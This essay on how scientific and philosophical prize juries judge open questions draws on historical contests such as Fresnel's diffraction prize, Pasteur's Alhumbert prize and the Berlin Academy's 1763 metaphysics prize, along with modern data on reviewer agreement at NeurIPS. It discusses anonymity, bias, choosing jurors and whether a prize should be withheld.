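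In 1817 the academy of sciences in Paris announced a prize for work on diffraction, to be awarded in 1819. Diffraction is the way light spreads and forms bright and dark fringes when it passes the edge of an object. Many French physicists believed that light consisted of particles. The question's wording suited this view, because entrants had to work out how rays moved near bodies.

Three of the five jurors, Pierre-Simon Laplace, Jean-Baptiste Biot and Siméon Denis Poisson, favoured the particle theory of light. François Arago favoured the wave theory and had worked with Augustin-Jean Fresnel, a young engineer who also thought light was a wave. The chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had no strong commitment to either theory. Fresnel submitted a wave theory of diffraction and won.

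He treated every point on the unblocked part of a wave as the source of a new small wave. He found the brightness at any place by adding up the small waves that reached it. These waves reinforce each other when they arrive in step and cancel when they arrive out of step.

Poisson noticed that the sum gave a strange answer for the shadow of a round disc. If light from a distant source falls on the disc, we can calculate the light reaching a point at distance b behind its centre by dividing the wave in the plane of the disc into thin rings of radius r. Light from a ring travels about r²/2b further to that point than light from the centre would. The area of a ring is proportional to the change in r² across it. So each equal step outwards in r² adds the same amount of light and lengthens the path by the same distance.

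The disc blocks the first of these steps, up to its own radius. The remaining series is the same as before but begins later, which delays the total without weakening it. The centre of the shadow should therefore be as bright as if the disc were not there.

This looked absurd, and in the usual version of the story Poisson meant it as a refutation. Arago tried the experiment with a disc two millimetres wide and found the bright spot. In the Académie des sciences' own retelling, its members then moved towards the wave theory and gave Fresnel the prize. The Académie adds that some historians think the story has been embellished.

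The most important of these critics is John Worrall, who examined the jury's report, written by Arago, in *Fresnel, Poisson and the White Spot* (1989). Arago described the bright spot only briefly and did not present it as the reason for the award. He paid much more attention to how well Fresnel's theory matched Fresnel's own measurements of the fringes beside the shadow of a straight edge. Physicists had long known about such fringes, so Worrall concluded that the jury gave no special weight to a successful prediction of something new.

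He also denied that the jurors changed their minds about light. Biot continued to defend the particle theory, and Poisson was still arguing with Fresnel several years later. The historian Dominique Pestre, quoted by the Académie des sciences, follows Worrall and says that Poisson was impressed by the elegance and mathematical consistency of Fresnel's work.

*State of the field*, a review of the philosophical debate about prediction, cites the philosopher Ronald Giere as disagreeing with this reading, and treats the case as an example of how hard it is to tell what past scientists valued. The report is good evidence of the reasons that five men with different views could agree on, but weaker evidence of what each of them thought. Arago may have kept quiet about the spot to avoid embarrassing Poisson or to get the others' signatures.

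Worrall's version is more encouraging for somebody choosing a jury, though. If he is right, jurors who still rejected the wave theory could give a prize to its best defender because Fresnel's numbers agreed with measurements that both sides accepted. The case would be less useful if the spot had converted the jurors, because it would only show that people stop opposing a theory once they believe it.

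Fresnel's jurors did not even have to decide which part of his theory was responsible for the bright spot. Leconte (2004), in *Predictive success, partial truth and skeptical realism*, shows that one can derive the spot from different parts of the theory, and that the derivation needs idealisations and fictions. A juror could admire the calculation and still believe that light was made of particles. The jurors in Berlin had no measurement that Euler and Wolff would both have relied on, because Wolff thought that people could measure only appearances.

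Poisson's example is also an argument for having opponents on a jury. He wanted to find a mistake in Fresnel's theory and had the mathematical skill to look for one, so he derived a consequence that Fresnel had not. A juror who favored the theory might never have done this. Poisson's hostility was useful because he turned it into a claim that Arago could test.

Still, the case is weaker evidence of fairness than its fame suggests. There was only one other entry, and the report criticised its author for apparently not knowing the earlier work of Thomas Young and of Fresnel himself. The jurors never had to choose between Fresnel and a good essay defending the particle theory. They deserve credit for awarding the prize when they could have withheld it, but a strong rival would have tested their fairness more.

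### Pasteur's prize and the charge of bias

In 1860 the same academy offered the Alhumbert prize for well-made experiments that threw new light on spontaneous generation, the idea that living things can arise from lifeless matter. The naturalist Félix Pouchet had recently published a long book defending the idea. Louis Pasteur argued that the microbes that appear in boiled liquids grow from germs carried in by the air.

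Pasteur opened sealed flasks of boiled liquid in different places and closed them again. Growth later appeared in eight of the twenty flasks opened near Arbois, but in only one of the twenty opened on a glacier above Chamonix. He argued that if air itself could start life, all the flasks should have behaved alike, whereas germs could be common in one place and rare in another.

Pasteur won the prize in 1862, after Pouchet had withdrawn. The historians John Farley and Gerald Geison argued in *Science, Politics and Spontaneous Generation in Nineteenth-Century France* (1974) that Pouchet had good reason to withdraw. None of the jurors sympathised with his view, and some had made their opinions known before they examined the entries.

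Farley and Geison thought the reasons went beyond science. In Napoleon III's France, people associated spontaneous generation with materialism and attacks on religion, and the academy was conservative. They also charged Pasteur with treating his results unevenly. When life appeared in liquids he had tried to protect from germs, he assumed an error in the experiment, but he counted the flasks that stayed clear as evidence for his theory.

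Nils Roll-Hansen replied in *Experimental Method and Spontaneous Generation* (1979) that the quality of the experiments was enough to explain the verdict. Pasteur looked for sources of contamination and removed them one at a time, while Pouchet was careless. On this account, the jurors' doubts about spontaneous generation were a reasonable conclusion from earlier work, not a political prejudice.

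Pouchet's publications give Roll-Hansen some support. In 1859 he reported an experiment in which he gave one flask air that had passed through sulphuric acid, which should have destroyed any germs, and left another open to ordinary air. On the twenty-fourth day he found mould in the first flask and none in the second. On either theory, the open flask should have gone mouldy at least as easily. A cautious experimenter would have suspected the apparatus, but Pouchet counted the result in his favour.

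The argument over the jurors' motives has never quite ended. After Geison returned to the subject in a book about Pasteur, the chemist Max Perutz objected that there was no clear evidence for the influence of politics and religion. A letter-writer in The New York Review of Books answered that people at the time had described the debate in those terms, and gave the English anatomist Richard Owen as an example. Owen was not a neutral witness, and such descriptions are evidence of how contemporaries saw the debate but don't show how any juror made up his mind.

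Both sides could be right about the verdict, because jurors can decide in advance, for bad reasons, and still give the prize to the best entry. To judge whether these jurors were fair, we would need to know if they would have rewarded a strong essay by a believer in spontaneous generation, and we can't know that because Pouchet withdrew. The Paris jury of 1819, by contrast, gave a prize to a man most of its members thought was wrong.

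In 1863 Pouchet and two colleagues ran experiments like Pasteur's in the Pyrenees and found growth in all their flasks. The academy appointed a second commission to settle the matter. Most of its members again sided with Pasteur, and Pouchet's party again withdrew, this time after a quarrel over which experiments to perform.

Pouchet had used an infusion of hay, while Pasteur usually used yeast water. In the 1870s biologists discovered that hay carries bacterial spores that survive boiling. If the commission had watched Pouchet boil and open his flasks, it might well have seen life appear in them, and somebody would have had to explain why. Pasteur's conclusion would still have been correct, but biologists might have discovered the spores sooner. A jury that drives away the losing side can reach the right answer and still miss something the losers had noticed.

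Jurors can therefore hold opinions on the question. Poisson held a strong one, and the jury was better for it. The problem in 1747 and 1862 was that jurors had taken a public position on the question during the contest or given away their verdict before reading the entries. An organiser can forbid both, and can replace a juror who breaks the rule. It also helps to name the jurors when the question is announced, so that an entrant like Pouchet can object before anybody has done the work. The jury ought to include, from the start, somebody like Arago who understands the unpopular side well enough to defend it.

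### What hiding the names prevents

Justi's prize also shows why academies hid names. When Wolff heard who had won, he wrote that he could not believe a lawyer in Sangerhausen understood the subject more deeply than Leibniz, and so he expected little of the essay before he had read it. He may have been right about Justi, but a juror who reasoned this way could never reward an unknown author for correcting a famous one. Under the motto system, the jurors did not learn Justi's name until they had voted, so they could not dismiss his essay for this reason.

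Modern experiments suggest that this kind of prejudice is common among experts. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent the same finance paper to several hundred reviewers. The Nobel laureate Vernon Smith had written it with a little-known younger researcher. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only his co-author's, and some saw neither.

| Name shown to reviewers | Share recommending rejection |
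|---|---|
| Little-known researcher | about 65% |
| No name | about 48% |
| Nobel laureate | about 23% |

The paper was identical each time, so the name alone made the difference. Some of the reviewers might argue that a laureate's record is evidence about his work. That is sensible when a reviewer cannot check the work, for example when deciding whether to trust somebody's data. But jurors for an essay prize can judge the argument directly. If juries on open questions relied on reputation, they would tend to reward opinions that were already respected, which an organiser can find out without offering a prize.

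The experiment is a limited guide to prizes because it involved only one paper in one field. Its reviewers also judged whether that paper was good enough to publish, whereas a jury compares entries with one another. It is still much better evidence than any of the historical cases, because nobody can rerun those contests with the entrants' names visible.

### Kovalevskaya's prize

The mathematician Sofia Kovalevskaya won the Paris academy's Bordin prize in 1888. The academy had asked for an important improvement to the theory of how a solid body moves. It received fifteen memoirs, all signed with mottoes instead of names. The jury thought so highly of Kovalevskaya's that the academy raised the prize from 3,000 to 5,000 francs.

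The jurors may well have known whose work they were reading, although people often say they were amazed to find a woman's name when they opened the envelope. Kovalevskaya had discussed the problem with leading French mathematicians when she visited Paris in 1886, and some biographers think the academy chose the subject with her research in mind. Very few people anywhere could have used the methods in her memoir. If the jurors really didn't know, the prize would be a good example of how anonymity can help an entrant, since hardly any university in Europe would have employed her.

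If the jurors did know that the entry was Kovalevskaya's, it probably made little difference to the result, because of the sort of answer she gave. Her subject was a heavy body that spins about a fixed point, like a top. Mathematicians could already solve its equations of motion completely in two general cases, one due to Euler and one to Joseph-Louis Lagrange, and Kovalevskaya found a third. In her case the body is equally hard to turn about two of its axes and half as hard about the other, and its centre of gravity lies in the plane of the two equal axes.

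The discovery depended on a new quantity that stays constant throughout the motion, in addition to the energy and the other constants already known. Jurors did not have to take the author's word for this, because they could calculate the quantity's rate of change from the equations of motion and see that it was zero. The answer did not depend on whether they knew the author or on her being a woman. They still had to decide whether the discovery was important, and their feelings about her could have influenced that decision.

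Jurors assessing a philosophical essay rely almost entirely on judgement, which was only part of the assessment in her case. They have to decide whether a distinction is useful or an objection is fatal, and liking the author can affect these decisions without their noticing. Hiding names therefore matters most in contests where the answers are hardest to check. But the author is often easy to recognise in these contests, because a philosopher's favourite examples and terms are distinctive.

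### When the jury can guess the author

Arago had encouraged Fresnel to enter, so he must have recognized Fresnel's entry even though it carried a motto in place of his name. Sulzer also knew in 1755 that he was judging his friend Künzli.

Reviewers today can identify authors more often in some fields than in others. Claire Le Goues and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to guess who wrote the papers they were reviewing. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess, mostly because the reviewer didn't try to name anyone. When reviewers did guess, they were right about 72% to 85% of the time.

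Hiding the names worked for most papers, even though many authors and reviewers belonged to the same research community. But when reviewers thought they recognised somebody, they were usually right. These conferences had hundreds of submissions. A juror judging a dozen entries on a problem that only thirty people study would have far fewer names to choose from.

Imperfect concealment can also be unfair in a way that open names are not. Jurors recognise the entrants they know, who are mostly established or well connected, but not the outsiders. If recognition helps, it helps only the insiders, and nobody can complain because the jury officially knew no names. Kovalevskaya had friends in Paris who wished her well, while a mathematician who had never been there had no such friends and no way of knowing that another entrant did.

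An entrant is less likely to be recognized if they show nobody a draft and publish nothing on the subject until after the award. Some contests require this. But the essay will be worse without other people's criticism, and the rest of the field has to wait for the ideas. These drawbacks are greatest in a small field where researchers normally post unfinished work online for comment. AI alignment is one such field, and there too people have complained about who sits on the juries.

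The Nine Dots Prize shows how well hiding entrants' names can work under easier conditions. The Kadas Prize Foundation launched it in 2016, with a research centre at the University of Cambridge and Cambridge University Press as partners. It offers $100,000 for an answer to a broad question about society. Entrants send a 3,000-word response and a plan for a short book, which the winner writes and the press publishes. A board of academics, writers and journalists judges the entries without seeing who wrote them.

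The first question was whether digital technologies are making politics impossible. It attracted more than 700 entries, and the winner was James Williams, a doctoral student who had worked at Google. Later winners included the Indian writer Annie Zaidi and Trish Lorenz, a journalist in Berlin. None of them was a famous scholar. A board that could see the names might have preferred a professor who had already written several books, particularly because it needed someone who could finish a book on time.

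The list of winners is only weak evidence of this, because the organisers do not publish the losing entries or their authors' names. Famous scholars can find publishers without entering a competition, so perhaps few of them entered.

Anonymity has a clearer benefit when the winner turns out to be close to the organiser. Joanna Kusiak, who won with an answer to a later question about the rule of law, worked at Cambridge. If the entrants' names had been visible, people would have wondered whether that had helped her. The board can reply that it didn't know whose entry it was. This is believable because the entrants come from everywhere and the board members work in many different subjects, so they are unlikely to have seen her draft or heard her give a talk about it.

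An organiser in a small field cannot give that answer honestly. Removing the names is still worthwhile, because jurors will fail to recognise some of the entrants, who are the ones with the most to lose from open names. But somebody outside the jury should keep the list of entrants and check it for the jurors' students, co-authors and friends. Otherwise the anonymity that protects entrants also hides the jurors' conflicts of interest. Sulzer, for example, could judge Künzli's essay because nobody at the Academy was supposed to know that Künzli had written it.

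After the jurors have scored the entries, but before the names are revealed, the organiser can also ask them to write down who they think wrote each one. If the entries they recognised scored much better than the rest, the jurors may have favoured people they knew, or well-known people may have written better essays. To help tell which, the organiser could give the same entries to a few competent readers who don't know the authors and see whether the gap disappears.

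## Judging an answer that nobody can check

Jurors who can't tell whether a conclusion is right can still judge whether an essay answers the question, whether its argument works, whether it contains anything new and whether a reader can follow it.

Relevance is the easiest of these to judge fairly. Jurors can tell whether an essay answers the published question even if they dislike the answer. Judging an argument is harder. Any competent reader can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, or that the author has ignored an obvious objection. But jurors must also decide whether the premises are plausible, and that depends on what they already believe.

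To judge novelty, jurors have to know the earlier literature and remember that an idea may be new only because everyone else saw what was wrong with it. Clarity deserves some reward because it makes mistakes easier to find. But people often explain a new idea badly the first time, so a jury that gives style a lot of weight will tend to prefer a polished account of familiar opinions.

Jurors could also ask whether an entry changed their minds. They would write down their own answer to the question before reading the entries, and again after each one. If an essay changes the minds of several jurors who started with different answers, they have probably learned something from it. But this test is unfair to an entry that defends what the jurors already believed. Clever rhetoric also changes minds, so each juror should name the argument that persuaded them and let the others try to rebut it.

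These criteria often favour different entries, so the jury has to decide how much weight to give each criterion. The academies rarely announced these weights in advance.

### Mendelssohn, Kant and the certainty of metaphysics

In June 1761 the Berlin Academy asked whether the truths of metaphysics, especially the first principles of natural theology and morality, can be as evident as those of mathematics. Entrants who answered no had to explain what kind of certainty these truths have, how far it can go and whether it is enough to convince us. Natural theology was the part of metaphysics that tried to establish truths about God by reason alone.

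The question concerned a dispute that had divided the Academy for years. Wolff had tried to prove philosophical claims the way geometers prove theorems, and Formey, the Academy's secretary, considered this Wolff's greatest achievement. Another member, Nicolas de Béguelin, thought such proofs were impossible. He argued that mathematics depends only on the principle that contradictions are false, while metaphysics also needs the principle that everything has a sufficient reason, and that this second principle is less certain.

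Prunea-Bretonnet (2015), in *La méthode philosophique en question*, describes how this quarrel had cooled by 1761. Wolff and Maupertuis were dead, and Sulzer, a moderate follower of Wolff, proposed the question. Harnack saw the question as another attack on Wolff. Prunea-Bretonnet finds that unlikely given who proposed it, and suggests Sulzer may have wanted Wolff to get a fairer hearing.

The Academy used its main terms loosely. The French version of the question was about "evidence", which then meant something like obviousness, while the German version was about equally clear proofs. Many entrants repeated the confusion. At least thirty people sent essays, and the class could not decide between number 20, by Moses Mendelssohn, and number 28, by Immanuel Kant.

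Mendelssohn's essay began by clearing up some of this confusion. He said that two things make a truth evident: certainty, which comes from strict deduction, and how easily the mind takes in and accepts a proof. He argued that metaphysics could be as certain as geometry but would always be harder to take in.

He gave several reasons. Mathematicians use signs that match the order of the things they stand for, while philosophers depend on arbitrary words. Nobody can fully understand one metaphysical idea without the others, so philosophers constantly have to go back to their foundations. Philosophers must also show that the things they describe exist, which geometers needn't do. Readers also have prejudices and passions about God and duty that they don't have about geometry.

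Kant thought the difference went deeper, and that mathematics and metaphysics needed different methods. A geometer can define a cone as the shape made by turning a right-angled triangle about one of its shorter sides, and the concept then contains only what the definition put there. A philosopher who wants to define time must first analyse an idea that everybody already has in a confused form, and he may never finish. Kant concluded that metaphysicians should stop imitating geometers and work as Newton had in physics, starting from what experience makes certain.

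After several tied votes, Sulzer, who headed the class, decided for Mendelssohn. The class also resolved to announce that Kant's essay had come as close as possible to winning and deserved the highest praise. In 1764 the Academy printed both essays, along with two others in Latin.

As in 1755, Sulzer preferred the essay that was closer to Wolff, which was Mendelssohn's. Jean Bernard Mérian admired it too, although he had been on the other side in the dispute over method, as an ally of Maupertuis. He summarised the essay for members who didn't read German, praised its style, and wrote that he had found in it one of the finest writers in Germany. Prunea-Bretonnet thinks Mérian had probably recognised the author.

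Style seems to have counted for a lot, which put Kant at a disadvantage. In the letter translated by Zweig, he admitted that he had taken little care over presentation and had included only some of his most important arguments, and he asked whether he could add a supplement. The jurors' verdict is therefore partly defensible, since jurors can't give credit for arguments an entrant left out.

Prunea-Bretonnet says that both contemporaries and later generations reversed the ranking, placing Kant's essay above Mendelssohn's. She finds Mendelssohn's essay elegant and learned but not very original, and thinks it defends an already outdated method. She credits Kant with concluding from the difference between mathematics and philosophy that no single method could serve both.

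Some of this judgement is hindsight. Kant became one of the most important philosophers in history, and scholars read his early essay partly to see how his later ideas developed. The contemporary Prunea-Bretonnet cites, the philosopher Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi, wrote that Mendelssohn's essay had disappointed him. But he published this in 1787, six years after Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, and his memory of how he felt in the 1760s may have changed.

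Kant's essay was also less novel in 1763 than it now appears. Crusius had already argued that philosophers and mathematicians work differently, and Kant and three of the anonymous entrants drew on him. A juror who had read these four essays might not have noticed how much further Kant had gone.

The verdict was still defensible. Mendelssohn answered each part of the question clearly, while Kant wrote mainly about method, which the Academy had not explicitly asked about. Kant's essay was more original and probably better argued. The Academy had not said how to weigh these qualities, so a jury could reasonably choose Mendelssohn if it gave most weight to relevance and clarity, though it should have chosen Kant if it cared most about novelty.

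The jurors recognised the two essays that later readers would care about most. The publisher frommann-holzboog, in its description of *Über die Deutlichkeit*, a planned edition of the anonymous entries, complains that the Academy did not really answer its question by honouring these two men. That is true, but a jury can say which essay is best without claiming to know the answer.

### Schopenhauer's two essays

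In 1837 the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences in Trondheim asked whether the freedom of the human will can be proved from self-consciousness. Arthur Schopenhauer, then a little-known German philosopher, saw the announcement in a journal from Halle. Steinsholt reports in *Arthur Schopenhauer Kan Menneskets frie Villie bevises af dets Selvbevidsthed?* that the society received three entries. The society gave Schopenhauer its gold medal on 26 January 1839 and made him a member.

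He answered no, arguing that by looking inside ourselves we can learn that we can do what we want, but not whether we could have wanted something else. He believed that everything a person does follows necessarily from their character and motives. If there is any freedom, he thought, it must lie in the character itself, beyond anything we can experience.

The Norwegian jurors did not have to accept this theory to give him the prize. They had asked what one kind of evidence could prove, so they could assess his answer without first deciding whether the will is free. An organiser can often make a question easier to judge by asking what would follow from some piece of evidence and leaving the larger question open.

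The Royal Danish Society of Sciences asked a broader question, whether the source and foundation of morals lie in an idea of morality found directly in consciousness, and in analysis of the other moral concepts that come from it, or in some other source of knowledge. Schopenhauer submitted his essay in July 1839 and argued that the basis of morality is compassion. His was the only entry, but in 1840 the society refused to give him the prize.

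The society denied Schopenhauer the prize mainly because it thought he had misunderstood the question. The jurors wrote that he had thought his task was to find a principle of ethics, when they had wanted above all to hear how ethics was connected with metaphysics. He had discussed that connection only in an appendix, which he described as going beyond what the society had asked.

The jurors had a weak case here, because their question did not mention metaphysics. *Prize essay on the basis of morals* (Janaway, 2009) reprints the question's long Latin preamble, which begins by describing the idea of morality as having its own, non-logical necessity. A philosopher could only guess from this that the society wanted to know where that necessity came from.

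The jurors could more fairly have complained that the essay was incomplete by Schopenhauer's own standards. He wrote in it that ethics needs support from metaphysics more urgently than any other subject does, but he only sketched that support. That would have been a criticism of his argument, though, and wouldn't have shown that he had answered the wrong question.

The judges also said that Schopenhauer had failed to prove that compassion was a sufficient foundation for ethics, and that he had been forced to admit this. A jury ought to raise objections like the charge of insufficient proof, but the judges didn't explain it. They were unfair to call what he wrote an admission. He wrote that compassion was, in a certain sense, enough to found ethics on, but that people would still want to know why compassion exists. Newton could not explain what causes gravity either, and this did not amount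 to admitting that gravity fails to explain the orbits of the planets.

The jurors missed a stronger objection, which was that they had asked about a source of knowledge and Schopenhauer had mostly described a motive. Compassion may explain why a judge feels sorry for a thief, but the judge still has to know whether it would be right to let the thief go. Schopenhauer could have replied that reason must guide compassion and that it is wrong to shield a criminal, since he held both views. But by pressing him on this, the jury would have tested whether his theory answered the question.

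Finally, the society complained that he had mentioned several eminent recent philosophers in an indecent way. The complaint was accurate. Schopenhauer despised Hegel, and in the printed essay he accuses the philosophers who came after Kant of telling fairy tales and throwing dust in their readers' eyes. An organiser can fairly require good manners in its rules, but rudeness about Hegel has no bearing on whether compassion is the basis of morality. By citing his rudeness as one of their reasons, the jurors made it easy to suspect that they had rejected the essay out of loyalty to the people it attacked.

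Schopenhauer published both essays in *The Two Fundamental Problems of Ethics* and stated on the title page that one had won its society's prize and the other had not. He also printed the Danish society's judgement. Philosophers still study both essays, and the rejected one has become a standard work on compassion. Its later reputation doesn't prove that it deserved the prize, but the jurors gave their reasons in writing, so readers can check them against the essay, and most of them don't hold up.

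### A plan for leaving the euro

Some open questions ask for a plan, which a jury can judge by thinking through what would happen if somebody followed it. In 2011 the British businessman Simon Wolfson offered £250,000, through the think tank Policy Exchange, for the best account of how countries could leave the euro. The prize attracted more than 400 entries, and a team led by the economist Roger Bootle won in 2012.

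Wolfson asked how a country could leave the euro, not whether any should, so an economist who hoped the euro would survive could still judge the entries. The jurors could check whether a plan dealt with problems everyone knew it would face. For example, depositors would move their money abroad if they expected a weaker currency, and lenders would go to court over which currency they were owed.

Bootle's team recommended that a government leaving the euro prepare in secret and close the banks briefly when it announced its decision. The government would exchange one euro for one unit of the new currency, then let the new currency fall in value. Jurors can find weak points in such a plan without knowing how an exit would turn out. They might ask how many officials and bankers would have to know the secret, and what the government should do if one of them talked.

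No country has left the euro, so nobody knows whether the plan would have worked. Greece closed its banks in 2015, when many people expected it to leave, but it kept the currency. The contest still shows that a jury can compare answers by how well they handle known difficulties. But the jury risks rewarding the most detailed plan, when the real difficulty may be one that no entrant thought of.

### How often expert judges agree

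Prize organisers almost never learn whether another jury would have chosen differently, because only one jury reads the entries. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, whose organisers have twice had two committees review the same papers independently.

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about a tenth of the submissions at random and split the reviewers into two committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with many more papers and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). This time the reviewers did not know that the papers they were reviewing had also gone to a second committee.

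| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two sets of reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees agreed about most papers, but mainly because both rejected them. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 23% figure for 2021 slightly understates the disagreement, because it counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the rest.

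The results for the papers the committees rated highest are more relevant to prizes. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other recommended 25. Only three papers were on both lists, which was hardly better than chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, and a prize with one winner is about as selective as a contest can be.

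However, a prize jury usually reads all the entries and compares them directly, whereas each conference reviewer saw only a few of the thousands of papers. The people who chose the special presentations also wanted papers that would interest a broad audience, so they may have disagreed more about breadth of appeal than about quality. A jury with a dozen essays could do better, although no experiment shows by how much.

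Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked senior reviewers about the papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the reviewers said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some disagreements arose because one committee had found a mistaken proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. A jury can reduce such errors by having its members share what they have found before they vote.

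Discussion helps less when jurors simply value different things. Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of this there was in 2014. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general generosity + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

They could estimate the second part because most reviewers had scored several papers. After they removed it, the other two parts had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

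If those opinions are independent, they partly cancel when a jury averages its scores. The share of variation that reflects agreed quality is then

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/n)

for a jury of n people. That is about 50% for one juror, 75% for three and 91% for ten. The first few extra jurors therefore help much more than later ones.

The formula also gives an expected correlation of about 0.75 between the average scores of two committees of three, but in 2014 the actual correlation was only 0.55. Reviewers of the same paper may influence each other, so part of their agreement may come from that influence rather than from the paper's quality. If jurors talk before they score, an organiser who adds more of them will gain less than the formula suggests.

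Cortes and Lawrence then looked at how often the papers had been cited seven years later. The reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers, and a weak one (0.22) among the 680 rejected papers that the pair could trace. They concluded that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at picking out strong ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

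The missing correlation is weaker evidence against the reviewers' scores than it seems. Citations measure influence rather than correctness, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a relationship hard to detect. But a prize jury also has to choose within a narrow range once it has discarded the weak entries and only a few good ones remain.

Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers should score rigour, clarity, originality and significance separately, and that the organisers should then agree how to combine the scores. Separate scores would have shown whether the Berlin jurors disagreed about Kant's and Mendelssohn's essays or only about how much style mattered, though they would not have made the jurors agree.

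The two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements, but Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public reviews from ICLR, another machine learning conference, to simulate what second committees would have decided. He estimates that they would have disagreed about 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. His method predicted too little disagreement when he checked it against the 2021 experiment, so the true figure may be higher.

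*APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models made more consistent decisions than human committees. But consistent judges can all be wrong in the same way. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would always agree if they accepted papers according to the number of references. AI models with similar training might share a preference that has just as little to do with quality.

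The order in which contestants appear can influence judges. The economists Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied the piano finals of the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, where contestants draw lots to decide who plays when. Pianists who played early in the week tended to finish lower. All the finalists had to play a concerto written for the competition, and the judges may have come to like it more as they heard it again. Essay juries can easily avoid this problem by giving each juror the entries in a different random order.

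If every juror scores the entries before the discussion, the organiser can also easily check how fragile the verdict is by working out who would have won without each juror in turn. In Berlin in 1763, removing one vote from either side would have broken the tie, so the jurors had good reason to praise both essays.

### Berlin's winners and their later standing

Ginsburgh and van Ours also found that placing high helped a pianist's later career even when the placing came from a lucky draw. If the same is true of essays, some winners are famous partly because they won, so their fame is weaker evidence that the jury chose well.

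The table lists ten philosophical contests, with the winners taken from Kant in the Classroom. Later scholars have compared the winner with the losing entries in only a few cases. For the others, the last column records what became of the essay or its author, which is a much rougher guide to how well the jury chose. The 1795 result doesn't count against the jury, which could not reward an essay that Kant never sent.

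| Prize year | Subject | Winner | Later standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1747 | Monads | Justi | Euler admitted that a losing entrant should have shared the prize |
| 1751 | Leibniz's determinism | Kästner | Better known as a mathematician |
| 1755 | Pope and optimism | Reinhard | Harnack dismissed the essay as insignificant |
| 1763 | Certainty in metaphysics | Mendelssohn | Scholars now rate Kant's essay higher |
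| 1768 | Whether we can destroy natural inclinations | Cochius | Two losing entrants, Garve and Meiners, became better known |
| 1771 | Origin of language | Herder | Still widely read |
| 1776 | The faculties of knowing and feeling | Eberhard | Beat Herder, but is now known mainly for his dispute with Kant |
| 1779 | The basic force | Pap de Fagaras | Little read |
| 1780 | Whether deception benefits the people | Becker and Castillon | The contest is better known than either essay |
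| 1795 | Progress in metaphysics since Leibniz and Wolff | Schwab (half), Reinhold and Abicht (a quarter each) | Kant's unsubmitted draft is better known than all three |

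## Withholding the prize, setting the question again or awarding it with reservations

A jury can rank a dozen essays and still think none answers the question. This was an ordinary problem for the academies, as Berlin's unawarded prizes show. Besides paying in full or paying nothing, the jury can postpone the prize, repeat the contest, pay the winner while listing the essay's faults, reward the closest attempt, or withhold the main prize and make smaller awards. It can also divide the money, as the Berlin jury did in 1780.

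### Putting off the prize

The Berlin Academy offered a prize, due in 1750, for a theory of the resistance a fluid exerts on a body moving through it. D'Alembert sent a Latin manuscript in 1749. He had reason to be hopeful, because a jury chaired by Euler had already given him the Academy's prize for an essay on the cause of winds.

Euler chaired the new jury too. The jury found no entry worthy and moved the prize to 1752, according to MAA's *The Nodding Sphere and the Bird's Beak*. Darrigol and Frisch write that it did so because no entrant had compared his theory with experiments. D'Alembert agreed that shipbuilders would need such a comparison, but he thought nobody would be able to solve the equations for a long time and that his essay deserved credit for its methods. He declined to enter again and published an enlarged French version of the essay in Paris in 1752.

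D'Alembert also complained about the timing. Grimberg, Pauls and Frisch think the Academy probably added its demand for experiments only in May 1750, after he had sent his essay (*Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem*, 2008).

D'Alembert was right about his methods. He was the first to derive partial differential equations for steady flow around a body symmetrical about an axis. These equations describe how the fluid's velocity changes from point to point, and physicists still treat the problem this way.

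Nobody could have met the jury's demand by following this theory strictly. D'Alembert's fluid had no internal friction, so it could only press at right angles to the body's surface, and the pressure at each point depended on how fast the fluid slid past. If the back of the body has the same shape as the front, and the fluid closes behind it just as it parted ahead of it, the pressure from behind pushes the body forwards exactly as hard as the pressure in front pushes it back. The total resistance is then zero.

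D'Alembert noticed this in his prize essay. Zero resistance contradicted experiment, so he avoided this result by supposing that the stream met and left the body at points that did not match. In 1768 he published the zero resistance as a paradox he could not explain. In 1846 the engineer Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant traced the paradox to the absence of friction in the theory.

An entrant who had drawn this conclusion in 1750 would have failed the Academy's test worse than anyone. Grimberg and colleagues argue that experiments held the subject back for a time by discouraging mathematicians from recognising that an ideal fluid behaves differently from a real one. The jurors could not have known this, and they were right to suspect that something was wrong with the theory. But they were wrong to make success in experiments a condition for any award. They could have rewarded the equations and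 set the comparison with experiment as the next question.

Postponement also gave the jurors time to work on the problem themselves. In August 1752 Euler read the Academy his first attempt at a general theory of fluid motion. He had been studying resistance since at least 1745, so there is no need to suspect plagiarism. But an entrant whose essay has been with an expert juror for two years will naturally wonder what the juror learned from it.

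### Three rounds on vibrating plates

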